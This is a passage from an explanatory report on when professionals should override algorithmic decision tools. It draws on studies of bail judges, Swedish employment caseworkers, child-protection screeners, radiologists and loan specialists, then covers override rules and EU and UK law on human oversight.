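Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher (standard error 0.5), an increase of about 15%, than it would have been if the tool had decided whom to release at the judges' own release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than the lottery. The other 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness, according to the published abstract.

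Judges' performance relative to the tool also persisted over time, which luck alone would not explain. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge who looked 1 point worse than the tool in the first half was on average 0.69 points worse in the second (standard error 0.27).

The 90% estimate is more precise than the 69% estimate. Its standard error is 6.1 percentage points, so the true share is probably above three quarters. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The comparison with the lottery is weaker because it requires an estimate for all defendants, including the high-scoring ones whom judges jailed most often.

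Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released misbehaved. If the estimate is right that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if released, then by a rough calculation only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have done so. That would mean judges jailed the safer people, which is surprising because they jailed defendants with high scores much more often, and those scores predict misconduct well. But given the standard error on the 14.7%, the figure for jailed defendants could be anything from zero to about 20%, so it is quite possible that the people judges jailed were riskier than the people they released.

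The comparison with the tool is more reliable because judges released 88% of the defendants whom the tool would have released, so the line doesn't have to be extended as far. The researchers also extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, then made the best and worst possible assumptions about everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. This result depends on the quasi-random assignment. Without it, best-case and worst-case assumptions about the people in jail show only that the share of judges doing worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

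Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But because more people would have been free, the number who misbehaved would have risen from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 defendants.

The law in this city tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge has little room to defend her decisions by saying she was pursuing other aims. She might still care more about violence than about a missed court date, but when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. Judges who beat the tool on accuracy also tended to beat it on racial fairness, so the weaker judges were not sacrificing accuracy for fairness.

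### What the better judges did differently

The researchers divided the judges into "high-skill" and "low-skill" groups. The high-skill group includes every judge with more than a 10% chance of truly matching or beating the tool, so it is broader than the 10% of judges who beat it, and some of its members probably do worse than the tool. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's (standard error 0.7), while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above (standard error 0.5).

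The overrides alone do not distinguish the two groups. Both groups overrode the tool about equally often, at the same points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked similar in the tool's data. Compared with what defendants' risk scores alone would suggest, both were about 2 percentage points more likely to release people charged with drug offences and 13 to 15 points less likely to release people on probation or parole.

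The best evidence that private information made the difference comes from models of the judges' decisions. Angelova and colleagues trained one model to predict the better judges' release decisions and another to predict the worse judges', using the same facts as the tool. Following either model would have produced almost the same misconduct rate, slightly above the tool's. The better judges' actual decisions led to a lower misconduct rate than their model's would have, while the worse judges' decisions led to a higher one. So the better judges gained something from information the model didn't have, and the worse judges would have done better to follow their own usual habits every time.

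Some of that extra information was in the report that judges read before the hearing. The weaker judges were much less likely to release people with no telephone number or with an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely than the better judges to release people whom a court officer had flagged for an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, even though those flags predicted misconduct.

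The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a stranger whom police had arrested for a serious violent crime while he was awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.2), while the better judges' rate barely moved. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) puts the weaker judges' lowest point at about 12 points down, in the second shift after the event. Among all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than 1 point for white ones. Misconduct did not fall detectably, so there is no sign that the extra caution prevented anything. This is very close to what people who see overrides as added error have in mind. (The difference between the two groups of judges falls just short of conventional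 significance.)

The groups also attached different conditions to release. The weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. The better judges were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, 7 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim and 13 points more likely to order supervision.

These conditions complicate the main result. The researchers treat a judge's low misconduct rate as a sign that she is good at choosing whom to release. If treatment and supervision reduce misconduct, judges with low rates may be no better than their colleagues at choosing whom to release, but may do more for the people they release. That would still be a good use of discretion, but it would not be evidence of skill at prediction. A court that taught other judges to copy these judges' release decisions without their conditions might gain nothing.

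Judges' experience, sex, race, party and whether they had a law degree made no detectable difference to their chances of being in the better group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it (standard error 12), but the researchers tested about eight characteristics, so there was roughly a one in three chance that at least one would look significant even if none had a real effect.

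In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. The researchers suggest teaching judges to concentrate on relevant facts like these, or adding the facts to the tool. Both suggestions are sensible, though the second works only if somebody records the facts in a form the tool can use. The survey is also too small to be strong evidence by itself.

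### Overrides in the Swedish employment service

The Swedish Public Employment Service provides a second large test, this time of a machine-learning tool instead of a point score. The government ordered the tool in 2019 to make assessments more consistent and accurate, according to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*. Rambjer analyses 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Jobseekers booked a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they would get, so caseloads were similar on average. Caseworkers saw the tool's recommendation but not the score behind it.

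The rules made some overrides harder than others. Caseworkers needed a committee's approval to send someone to job-search assistance, which is coaching by private firms, when the tool had recommended something else. If the tool recommended that assistance and they decided against it, they only had to record a reason. Overall, they departed from the tool's choice between independent search and a programme in 13.5% of cases.

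Rambjer adapts the method from the bail study. If a caseworker is good at spotting people who don't need help, many of the people they tell to search on their own will find jobs. Rambjer therefore measures the share of these independent searchers who start full-time work within six months, and compares it with the share who would have done so if the tool's recommendations had been used to select the same number of people.

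On average, the caseworkers' share was 1.3 percentage points lower than the tool's, and only 20% of them beat the tool. But 71% beat a random allocation, and the average caseworker did 0.5 points better than random. One sentence in the paper describes this as a loss, but the table and the 71% both indicate a gain. These caseworkers had some ability to predict who would find work, but the tool's predictions were better.

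The agency put the tool's accuracy at 68%, against 57% for random classification, and replaced it with an updated version in April 2023 because it performed poorly. The agency had also made the tool less effective by adding a rule that raised the score people needed for independent search the longer they had been unemployed. With the original scores, the tool would have beaten a random allocation by 2.8 points, and with the rule it did so by 1.8. The rule, which nobody counted as an override, therefore reduced the tool's advantage on this measure by about 1 point, nearly as much as all the caseworkers' overrides did.

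A loss on this measure is not necessarily a mistake. As the earlier payoff formula showed, a caseworker may give a place to someone with fairly good prospects because that person would benefit more from it. If caseworkers were doing this well, more people would find work overall. Rambjer finds the opposite in the short run. After six months, the share of jobseekers in full-time work was about 1.4 percentage points lower for a caseworker with an average override rate than for one who never departed from the tool.

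After twelve months the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. People in a programme have less time to look for jobs, so an early count makes any caseworker who uses programmes generously look bad. Rambjer gets similar results when she leaves out people still in a programme, which weakens this explanation, but her data can't show benefits that take longer than a year to appear.

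#### Which reasons were good ones

The recorded reasons make it possible to judge some kinds of override separately. The next table covers people who looked for work alone although the tool had recommended job-search assistance. It compares the share who found full-time work within six months with the 55.6% expected among jobseekers in general.

| Recorded reason | Jobseekers | Difference from 55.6%, in percentage points |
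|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will soon start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Likely to find work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Gets help from a transition organisation run by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the assistance | 195 | −32.0 |

The first reason is the clearest case of private information, since the tool has no data showing that someone starts a job next month. The second is a judgment, and it was also better than chance. The tool had marked these people as needing help, so the 6.8 points probably understate how much the caseworkers knew about them. Rambjer is cautious about this conclusion because only 47 caseworkers gave that reason.

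Very few of the people who declined help found work. The caseworker could have insisted, and a refusal could then have led to a sanction. These overrides were poor predictions, but the caseworkers may not have been trying to predict anything. Someone who believes that adults should be free to turn down coaching will not judge the overrides wrong just because few of those adults found work. Caseworkers had no real choice about company board members, who were not eligible for the programme. Some board members may also have been earning money that payroll records miss.

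An average across all overrides would mix these together. An institution that records the reasons for overrides can keep the kinds that work and question the rest, which is more useful than knowing that overrides make decisions 1.3 points worse on average.

Jobseekers may be a better source of private information than their caseworkers. *Predicting re-employment* (2023) compares a machine-learning prediction with jobseekers' own estimates of their chances and with their caseworkers' expectations. The jobseekers' estimates sometimes contained useful information, and the caseworkers' expectations contained less. An agency might therefore gain more by asking jobseekers to estimate their chances and adding their answers to the tool's inputs than by relying on caseworkers' expectations.

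#### Natives and immigrants

The tool recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Caseworkers sent 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives, narrowing the gap almost entirely by sending more natives. Rambjer calls the tool's gap a bias against natives, because it is much wider than the difference in the two groups' chances of finding work.

That conclusion needs more support. Under her test, an allocation is fair when each group's share of places is inversely proportional to its average chance of a job. But the tool gives places only to the 9% or so of people with the worst prospects, and a modest difference between averages becomes a large one at the extremes. If prospects in each group followed a bell curve with the same spread, averages half a standard deviation apart would produce shares of 6.6% and 16.1%, even if every prediction were perfect. The shares alone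 therefore don't prove that the tool exaggerates the difference between natives and immigrants, though it may well do so.

Among natives, caseworkers who overrode the tool more often had fewer people in work after six months. The share in work was about 1.6 percentage points lower for a caseworker with an average override rate than for one who always followed the tool. The estimate for immigrants is also negative, at about 0.9 points. Rambjer describes this effect as zero, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the effect on natives. The caseworkers' overrides therefore gave the two groups more similar access to programmes but left fewer people in work in the short term, possibly immigrants as well as natives.

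### Child-protection workers and mistaken scores

Evidence from Allegheny County's call workers is more favorable to professionals. For a time, a technical fault made the county's tool show them wrong risk scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the correct ones. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

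This is close to the earlier test for automation bias with planted errors, except that these errors were accidental. Workers were not following the screen blindly, and full automation would have let every one of those errors through. But a worker needs only a rough idea of a family's risk to notice that a score is badly off. Improving on a correct score is much harder, and the bail judges mostly failed to do it. The two results are compatible, because the same person could catch a broken tool's errors and still be unable to improve on a working tool.

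*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) examined the same county's decisions by race. The disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation would have been 20% if the tool had decided alone, and workers reduced it to 9%. The main finding held when the researchers repeated the analysis with updated data the county later sent them.

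The more serious challenge is that the tool has never decided alone in Allegheny County, so its 20% disparity is an estimate for a hypothetical policy and depends on that policy's cut-off. A smaller disparity also doesn't show that workers investigated the right families, since a worker could reduce it by ignoring real danger to Black children or by investigating more white families without good reason.

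The choice of comparison can change whether workers or the tool get credit for reducing racial disparity. Workers seem to reduce it when compared with a tool deciding alone, while the tool seems to reduce it when compared with workers deciding alone. Stockholm University's summary of the trial by Grimon and Mills reports that giving workers access to a tool reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children, while maltreatment-related hospitalisations fell. The trial is stronger evidence because it also measured harm to children. *Better Together?* adds an estimate of what the tool would have done without workers, and concludes that the two together did better on both efficiency and equity. Discretion therefore seems to have been worth keeping in that agency, but this conclusion is less secure than the randomised result because nobody tried letting the tool decide alone.

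### Hiring, medicine and lending

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied firms that introduced a job test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers could override the test by hiring applicants it rated poorly over those it rated well. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary, managers with high override rates ended up with worse hires. If managers had overridden the test mainly because they had spotted good candidates it missed, those who overrode it more often should have made better hires.

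This finding is consistent with the warning about override rates, because the study compares overrides with how the hires turned out. The rate alone would not have shown whether the overrides helped. The study's weakness is that firms don't assign applicants to managers at random. A manager in a town with few good applicants may have to hire people with low scores, and would then have both more overrides and worse hires through no fault of his own. Hoffman and colleagues tried to address this by comparing managers who had similar applicants. Rambjer uses a similar approach but can rely on the booking system to make her caseworkers comparable, and they show the same pattern over six months.

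Medical guidelines raise the same question, although they aren't predictions. Angelova and colleagues cite two studies that suggest different answers. Abaluck and colleagues found that patients' measurable expected benefit did not justify most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines. Doctors have strong reasons to choose well for their own families, so some departures may reflect expertise, but doctors may instead be overconfident about their families' care as well as their patients'.

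*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a field experiment in which letting lenders adjust an AI-based credit model improved on the model alone. Discretion might suit lending better than bail. A lender who has dealt with a borrower for years may have heard that his biggest customer is about to leave, and she soon finds out whether he pays. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a printed report before hearings that lasted less than five minutes. They had little private information to add, and they never learned what the people they jailed would have done if released.

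### Why the tool wins in one bail study and loses in another

In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool outperformed about nine in ten judges. In Wisconsin, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool alone did no better than the judge, and did clearly worse on some measures. Both results can be right because the researchers studied different questions.

The biggest difference between the two studies is how they handled the release rate. In the city, the researchers adjusted the tool's cut-off until it released as many people as each judge did. The Wisconsin researchers used the tool's recommendations unchanged, and these were harsher than the judge's decisions. In cases where the judge hadn't seen the recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge required it 25% of the time. A tool can rank people better than a judge does and still do worse in that kind of comparison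 because someone set its cut-off too low.

Here is a made-up example with 1,000 defendants, of whom 250 would offend if released without cash bail.

| | Demands for cash bail | Needless demands | Offenders released without cash bail | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 170 | 170 | 340 |
| Tool with its own cut-off | 365 | 250 | 135 | 385 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |

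The tool's scores are the same in both rows, but it makes 45 more mistakes than the judge when it uses its own cut-off and 20 fewer when it is set to the judge's rate. An evaluator using the Wisconsin approach would therefore favour the judge, and one using the city approach would favour the tool.

How bad each kind of error is also matters more in Wisconsin. At equal rates, the weights given to the errors make no difference, as with the caseworker and the tool earlier, so the tool in the last row does better than the judge. With its own cut-off, the tool makes 80 more needless demands than the judge and releases 35 fewer offenders, so it does better only if releasing an offender is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless demand. The real Wisconsin result also depended on such a ratio.

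The tools and the judges also differed. The city's score predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model, while Griffin and colleagues suspected that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County. The Wisconsin judge had more information than a form read before a five-minute hearing, and so may have had more useful private information. If one judge in ten can beat a good tool, a county with only a few bail judges might have one of them.

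The methods differ in how much they assume. The Wisconsin researchers bounded the unknown outcomes and accepted an inconclusive answer where the bounds were wide. The city study gets a more precise answer by fitting a line to data from different judges. To do the same, the Wisconsin researchers would have needed many judges who released very different shares of similar defendants.

A court that can change its tool's cut-off should give more weight to the comparison at equal rates, because a badly chosen cut-off is easy to fix and provides little evidence of whether judges improve decisions. If a court must take the recommendations as the supplier or the state wrote them, it should compare its judges with those recommendations, including the cut-off. In the example, the first court would find that its judges' overrides made decisions worse, while the second would be right to let its judges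 keep overriding.

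## Setting the rules for following and overriding

An institution has options between free discretion and a binding rule. It can change what the tool shows, when professionals see it, what effort or penalties an override involves, who may override, and which cases a person reviews.

### What to show

If a tool shows only a prediction, the professional decides how much risk is too much. That makes sense when the stakes differ from case to case, as when a judge knows that a defendant would lose his home if jailed. It fails when professionals misread the number, like the Douglas County caseworkers who called a score of 12 out of 20 neutral, or when each professional picks a different cut-off.

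A recommendation applies the same cut-off to everyone and can change decisions a lot, as it did in Kentucky. But it doesn't show how close a case was to the cut-off. A borrower with a 51% chance of repaying and one with a 99% chance are both marked "approve".

Hiding that difference can be an advantage, according to an experiment in *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025). The researchers asked 149 US loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to make hypothetical decisions on real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender. The lender had approved all of these loans, so the researchers knew who had repaid on time. Each specialist decided ten cases in each of five conditions and earned 10 cents for every correct decision. In one condition, they saw only the application. In another, they also saw a machine-learning tool's estimate of the chance of repayment.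 In the other three, instead of the estimate itself, they saw only whether it was above or below a threshold.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and exact percentage | 69.8% |
| Application and "above or below 30" | 68.8% |
| Application and "above or below 50" | 73.8% |
| Application and "above or below 70" | 66.6% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and the tool alone 82%. Specialists were 4.0 percentage points more accurate (standard error 1.7) when shown "above or below 50" than when shown the exact percentage, which closed about a third of the gap between their accuracy and the tool's. (The paper's introduction gives 40%, but its accuracy figures imply a third.) They were also about 7% faster with "above or below 50".

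The message "above 50" helped because users gave the tool too little weight, which made them too ready to override a score of 55. The message covers both 55 and 95, so it sounds more convincing than a 55 would. The thresholds of 30 and 70 didn't help because they group together applications that call for different decisions.

A specialist who weighed all the evidence correctly could only do worse by seeing less of it. But once the tool's estimate was known, these specialists' own views of an application did not help to predict repayment, and the coarser message worked by getting them to follow the tool more often. A lender who has heard that a borrower is about to lose his biggest customer, however, needs to know whether the tool's estimate was 51 or 99, because that affects whether her news should change the decision. *Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) finds more generally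 that choosing what to show people does least to correct their mistakes in the decisions where information is most valuable to someone who uses it properly.

### Recording a judgment first

An institution can require professionals to write down a decision before they see the tool's output. This preserves information that only they have and gives the institution an unaided decision for comparison in every case. But professionals might then defend their first answer, as the Douglas County teams may have done.

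Dreyfuss and Hoong also randomised when specialists estimated the chance of repayment. In most cases the specialists did so both before and after seeing the second piece of information, and in a random tenth they did so only afterwards. The timing had no systematic effect on their decisions. This is mildly reassuring, but no manager was going to compare their two estimates, and a caseworker may be more stubborn if her supervisor can see that she changed her mind.

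### The radiology experiments

Professionals who have useful private information may do no better when they are also given a good prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to assess old chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital system. The predictions came from CheXpert, an image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It estimates the probability of each abnormality from the image alone. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw CheXpert's probabilities and, separately, the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results).

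Most of the radiologists (159) assessed 60 different patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. Another 33 assessed each of 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats so that they would forget their earlier answers. The other 35 assessed 50 patients first without the tool and then with it. The repeats let the researchers measure how the tool changed a radiologist's assessment of the same patient.

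Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the standard was the judgment of five experienced chest specialists. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%, and "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The panel saw the patient's history as well as the image, which puts the tool at a disadvantage and probably favors radiologists who also had the history.

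The tool alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing them its probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the tool's on average, but no closer to the panel's. Showing them the history reduced their average error by 4%. A formula that combined the radiologists' estimates with the tool's in the best way would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, so using both could have improved accuracy.

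The average effect was zero because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Seeing the tool's prediction helped radiologists when it gave a high probability that a condition was absent, and hurt them when it was uncertain. Extra information can't make someone's decisions worse on average if she knows how much weight to give it, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly.

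Agarwal and colleagues describe how they combined it with an equation in log odds, where the log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)):

final log odds = b × evidence from the tool + d × radiologist's own log odds

If someone combines the evidence correctly, b and d both equal 1, and "evidence from the tool" means only what the tool adds to what she already knows. The best-fitting estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so radiologists gave the tool far too little weight. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

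Automation neglect alone would waste much of the tool's value, but it wouldn't make anyone's judgments worse, because professionals would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The harm came from a second mistake. They treated the tool's reading as independent of their own when both came from the same image.

Suppose a condition affects 20% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%. The tool, using the same shadow, estimates 40%. She has already taken the shadow into account, so the tool's lower number should probably make her less confident. But if she treats the 40% as new evidence of disease because it is twice the usual rate, her answer rises to about 65% under the estimated weights.

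The data fit this account. When the tool's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with it than without it, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. In the 22.5% of assessments where the model implied that ignoring the overlap would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, the tool increased the average error by 4.2 percentage points. The error fell by 9.5 points in the 25.1% of assessments where the model predicted a clear benefit, and rose by 3.2 points in the rest.

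### Dividing cases between tool and professional

Until radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, a hospital could assign each case to either the tool or a radiologist working without it. Agarwal and colleagues found that when the tool was confident a condition was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who could see its output. When it was unsure, radiologists did better without it. Showing them the output also slowed them by about 4%.

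For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the most accurate division of cases between radiologists and the tool made fewer costly errors than radiologists alone and saved $4.90 of radiologist time per patient. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the tool should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should read 51% of cases, most of them without the tool.

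The researchers calculated this division from their data but did not test it. Radiologists might read the hard cases differently if they knew they were getting only those. CheXpert dates from 2019 and uses only images, so a newer system that could also read the patient's history might leave radiologists with less to add.

A later experiment did put such a division into practice, with ordinary people checking facts. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) first showed 1,501 people statements based on Wikipedia, each with the language model GPT-4o's estimate of how likely it was to be true. They then used the results to predict how accurate other arrangements would be.

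| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 67.3% |
| People see one of three levels of probability | 73.2% |
| Model alone | 73.3% |
| People see the exact probability | 73.5% |
| Model decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% |
| Model decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% |

The researchers then tested every arrangement except the model alone on a new group, and each result came within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. The results of the last two arrangements did not differ significantly, so showing people the model's probabilities added almost nothing once the model had decided the cases it was confident about.

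The exact probability did about as well as the simpler signal here, unlike in the loan experiment. Fact-checkers could look things up, so they had their own information to combine with the model's, while the loan specialists had none. The researchers estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

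An institution that divides cases this way loses its check on mistakes the tool makes with high confidence. In Allegheny County, call workers noticed many of the wrong scores that a technical fault had produced. If the county had let the tool decide whenever its score was extreme, nobody would have reviewed the cases with extreme scores. A hospital could reduce this danger by having a radiologist read a random sample of the cases the tool classifies with high confidence.

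### Whether combinations usually help

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest survey of this question, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23 standard deviations). The losses were in decision-making tasks. MIT Sloan's summary lists the more promising cases, such as tasks where people outperform the AI and tasks that involve creating content.

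Requiring people and algorithms together to outperform the better of the two alone is a demanding test. On average, the combinations outperformed people working alone, which may be the comparison that matters to a court that has to keep its judges. The experiments are also old for this technology, since Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that the experiments' designs are partly to blame, because they gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. This is plausible, and an institution could respond by telling professionals how their past cases turned out. But the fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement and still gave the model too little weight. Learning is even harder for a bail judge, who can't see how detained defendants would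 have behaved if released.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a limit on what any fixed formula for combining two opinions can guarantee. The theorem applies to forecasters whose probabilities are right on average, so that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Any rule that turns their probabilities into a yes-or-no decision will sometimes do worse than the worst forecaster, unless it essentially always follows the same one. Under that exception, the other party can step in only to correct obvious errors. Knowing how the two parties' errors are related can make better combinations possible, so an institution needs data from its own cases before it chooses a formula.

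### Written reasons and supervisor approval

Requiring a written reason for each override takes little time and can produce useful records. The Swedish employment service's records made it possible to distinguish caseworkers who knew that someone was about to start a job from those who had accepted a refusal of help. The requirement has little effect when a couple of words are enough, as in Kentucky, or when staff learn which phrase the form accepts. It also encourages caseworkers to follow the tool, because a tired caseworker can save two minutes by agreeing. An institution can reduce that pressure by requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements too.

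Supervisor approval costs more. Suppose a correct override is worth £1,000 compared with following the tool, a wrong one costs £1,000, and each review takes £50 of a supervisor's time. The supervisor blocks half of the wrong overrides, but also a fifth of the correct ones. If q is the share of proposed overrides that are correct, the approval step gains, per proposal,

(1 − q) × 0.5 × £1,000 − q × 0.2 × £1,000 − £50

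The step gains £30 (£200 − £120 − £50) when 60% of overrides are correct, loses £40 when 70% are correct, and breaks even at about 64%.

If overrides are usually wrong, however, the institution would do better to ban them than to pay someone to review them. Compared with always following the tool, allowing overrides with approval is worth

q × 0.8 × £1,000 − (1 − q) × 0.5 × £1,000 − £50

per proposal, which is negative when q is below about 42%. The approval step is therefore the best of the three policies only in the middle of the range. The range moves up if wrong overrides cost more, as they might when a caseworker leaves a child in danger.

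| Cost of a wrong override | Ban overrides if the share correct is | Require approval if it is | Allow overrides freely if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | below 42% | 42–64% | above 64% |
| £3,000 | below 67% | 67–85% | above 85% |

Paying a supervisor to review overrides is never worthwhile if she can't tell good ones from bad ones. She blocks both kinds equally often, which has the same effect as banning a share of overrides at random, but the institution also has to pay for the review.

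The calculation also assumes that professionals still propose every override they would otherwise have made, but some will give up to avoid the paperwork. If 60% of overrides are correct and costs are equal, an unreviewed override is worth £200 on average (0.6 × £1,000 − 0.4 × £1,000). Review adds £30 to the value of each override, but each one abandoned loses the full £200. If staff drop good and bad overrides equally often, the review step produces a net loss once they abandon more than about 13% of them.

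Review costs can also affect the advice. Wenxiao Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a supplier that shares the losses from errors with a professional who must pay to open a review. The supplier's best strategy is to design its advice around the point at which the professional would open a review, and it may give the same advice in cases that would call for opposite decisions without a review. An institution with a review step should therefore ask its supplier for the scores as well as the advice.

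### A limited number of overrides

A professional with a quota of overrides has to save them for the cases where they matter most. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who assigns a scarce place to one of two households in each period. The default gives the place to the household in greater need, but the other household would sometimes benefit more. The caseworker has a fixed number of overrides and should use one only if the gain exceeds the value of keeping it for later.

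Suppose she has one override left for her last two decisions. In half of all decisions, the default is best and an override would gain nothing. In the other half, an override would gain either 2 or 10 extra months of stable housing, with equal probability. Saving the override for the final decision is worth 3 months on average (half of 6), so in the first decision she should pass up a gain of 2 but take a gain of 10. If the possible gains were 5 and 7 instead, saving it would still be worth 3 months, but she should use it in the first decision if it would help at all. She has more reason to wait when some of the possible gains are rare but very large.

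Doubling every gain would also double the value of waiting, so the caseworker would override in exactly the same cases. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for a broad class of distributions. A manager therefore can't tell from the number of overrides how much good they do, even if the caseworker uses them perfectly.

The researchers compare the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. When places in a type of housing had recently become free, departures from the usual assignment shifted towards that type. Departures were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year. The shift towards newly free housing fits a caseworker who overrides more when doing so has a smaller downside, but the researchers acknowledge that the timing pattern could come from staffing and intake schedules. They reconstructed the "default" rule from the data with decision trees, so the study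 doesn't show how caseworkers would respond to a formal quota on overriding a displayed recommendation.

The model assumes that the caseworker can tell how much each override would gain, which many professionals misjudge. If her overrides are mostly mistakes, a quota limits the damage. A strict quota fails when an urgent case arrives after she has used it up, so an institution could require approval for further overrides instead of forbidding them.

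### Overrides for professionals with a proven record

In the mid-Atlantic bail study, about one judge in ten beat the tool, and differences between judges persisted over time. It seems sensible to let those who beat it override its recommendations and require the rest to follow them.

It is hard to identify the staff who override well. Someone whose overrides are right 60% of the time needs about 200 of them, all with known outcomes, to have an 80% chance of showing that she does better than 50%. The Swedish caseworkers made about 147 decisions each in a year and overrode the tool in about 20, so reaching 200 overrides would take roughly ten years. Combining each person's record with the average for her colleagues would help, but many results would still be inconclusive. New staff would also need a period when they could override freely, or they could never build up a record.

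A more modest use of individual records is to adjust what each person sees. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each loan specialist the threshold that suited her would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points, but this is a prediction from their model that they did not test in a new experiment. Courts might also find this approach easier to defend than giving some judges more power than others over the same kind of case, which would invite appeals.

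### What the law requires of the human role

The law prohibits or restricts some of these arrangements. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions, all of which require safeguards, cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can contest the decision, give their own view and demand human intervention. A lender that let a tool decide easy cases without human involvement would need one of these exceptions.

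Having a person sign off on a decision does not always take it outside Article 22. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could deny making any decision, and the lender would be unable to explain the score.

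The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. That is only an agreement rate. An institution that wants to know whether its staff draw strongly on a score would learn more by hiding the score in some cases. It is less settled how far the ruling extends beyond credit agencies, for example to a score that an employment office produces for its own caseworkers.

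The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used in credit, recruitment, public benefits and the courts. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. Under Article 26, institutions that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

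These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 14 will require effective oversight without setting a measure of it, such as how many planted errors a reviewer must catch.

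The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". Most such decisions are now lawful if the institution tells people about them and lets them respond, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

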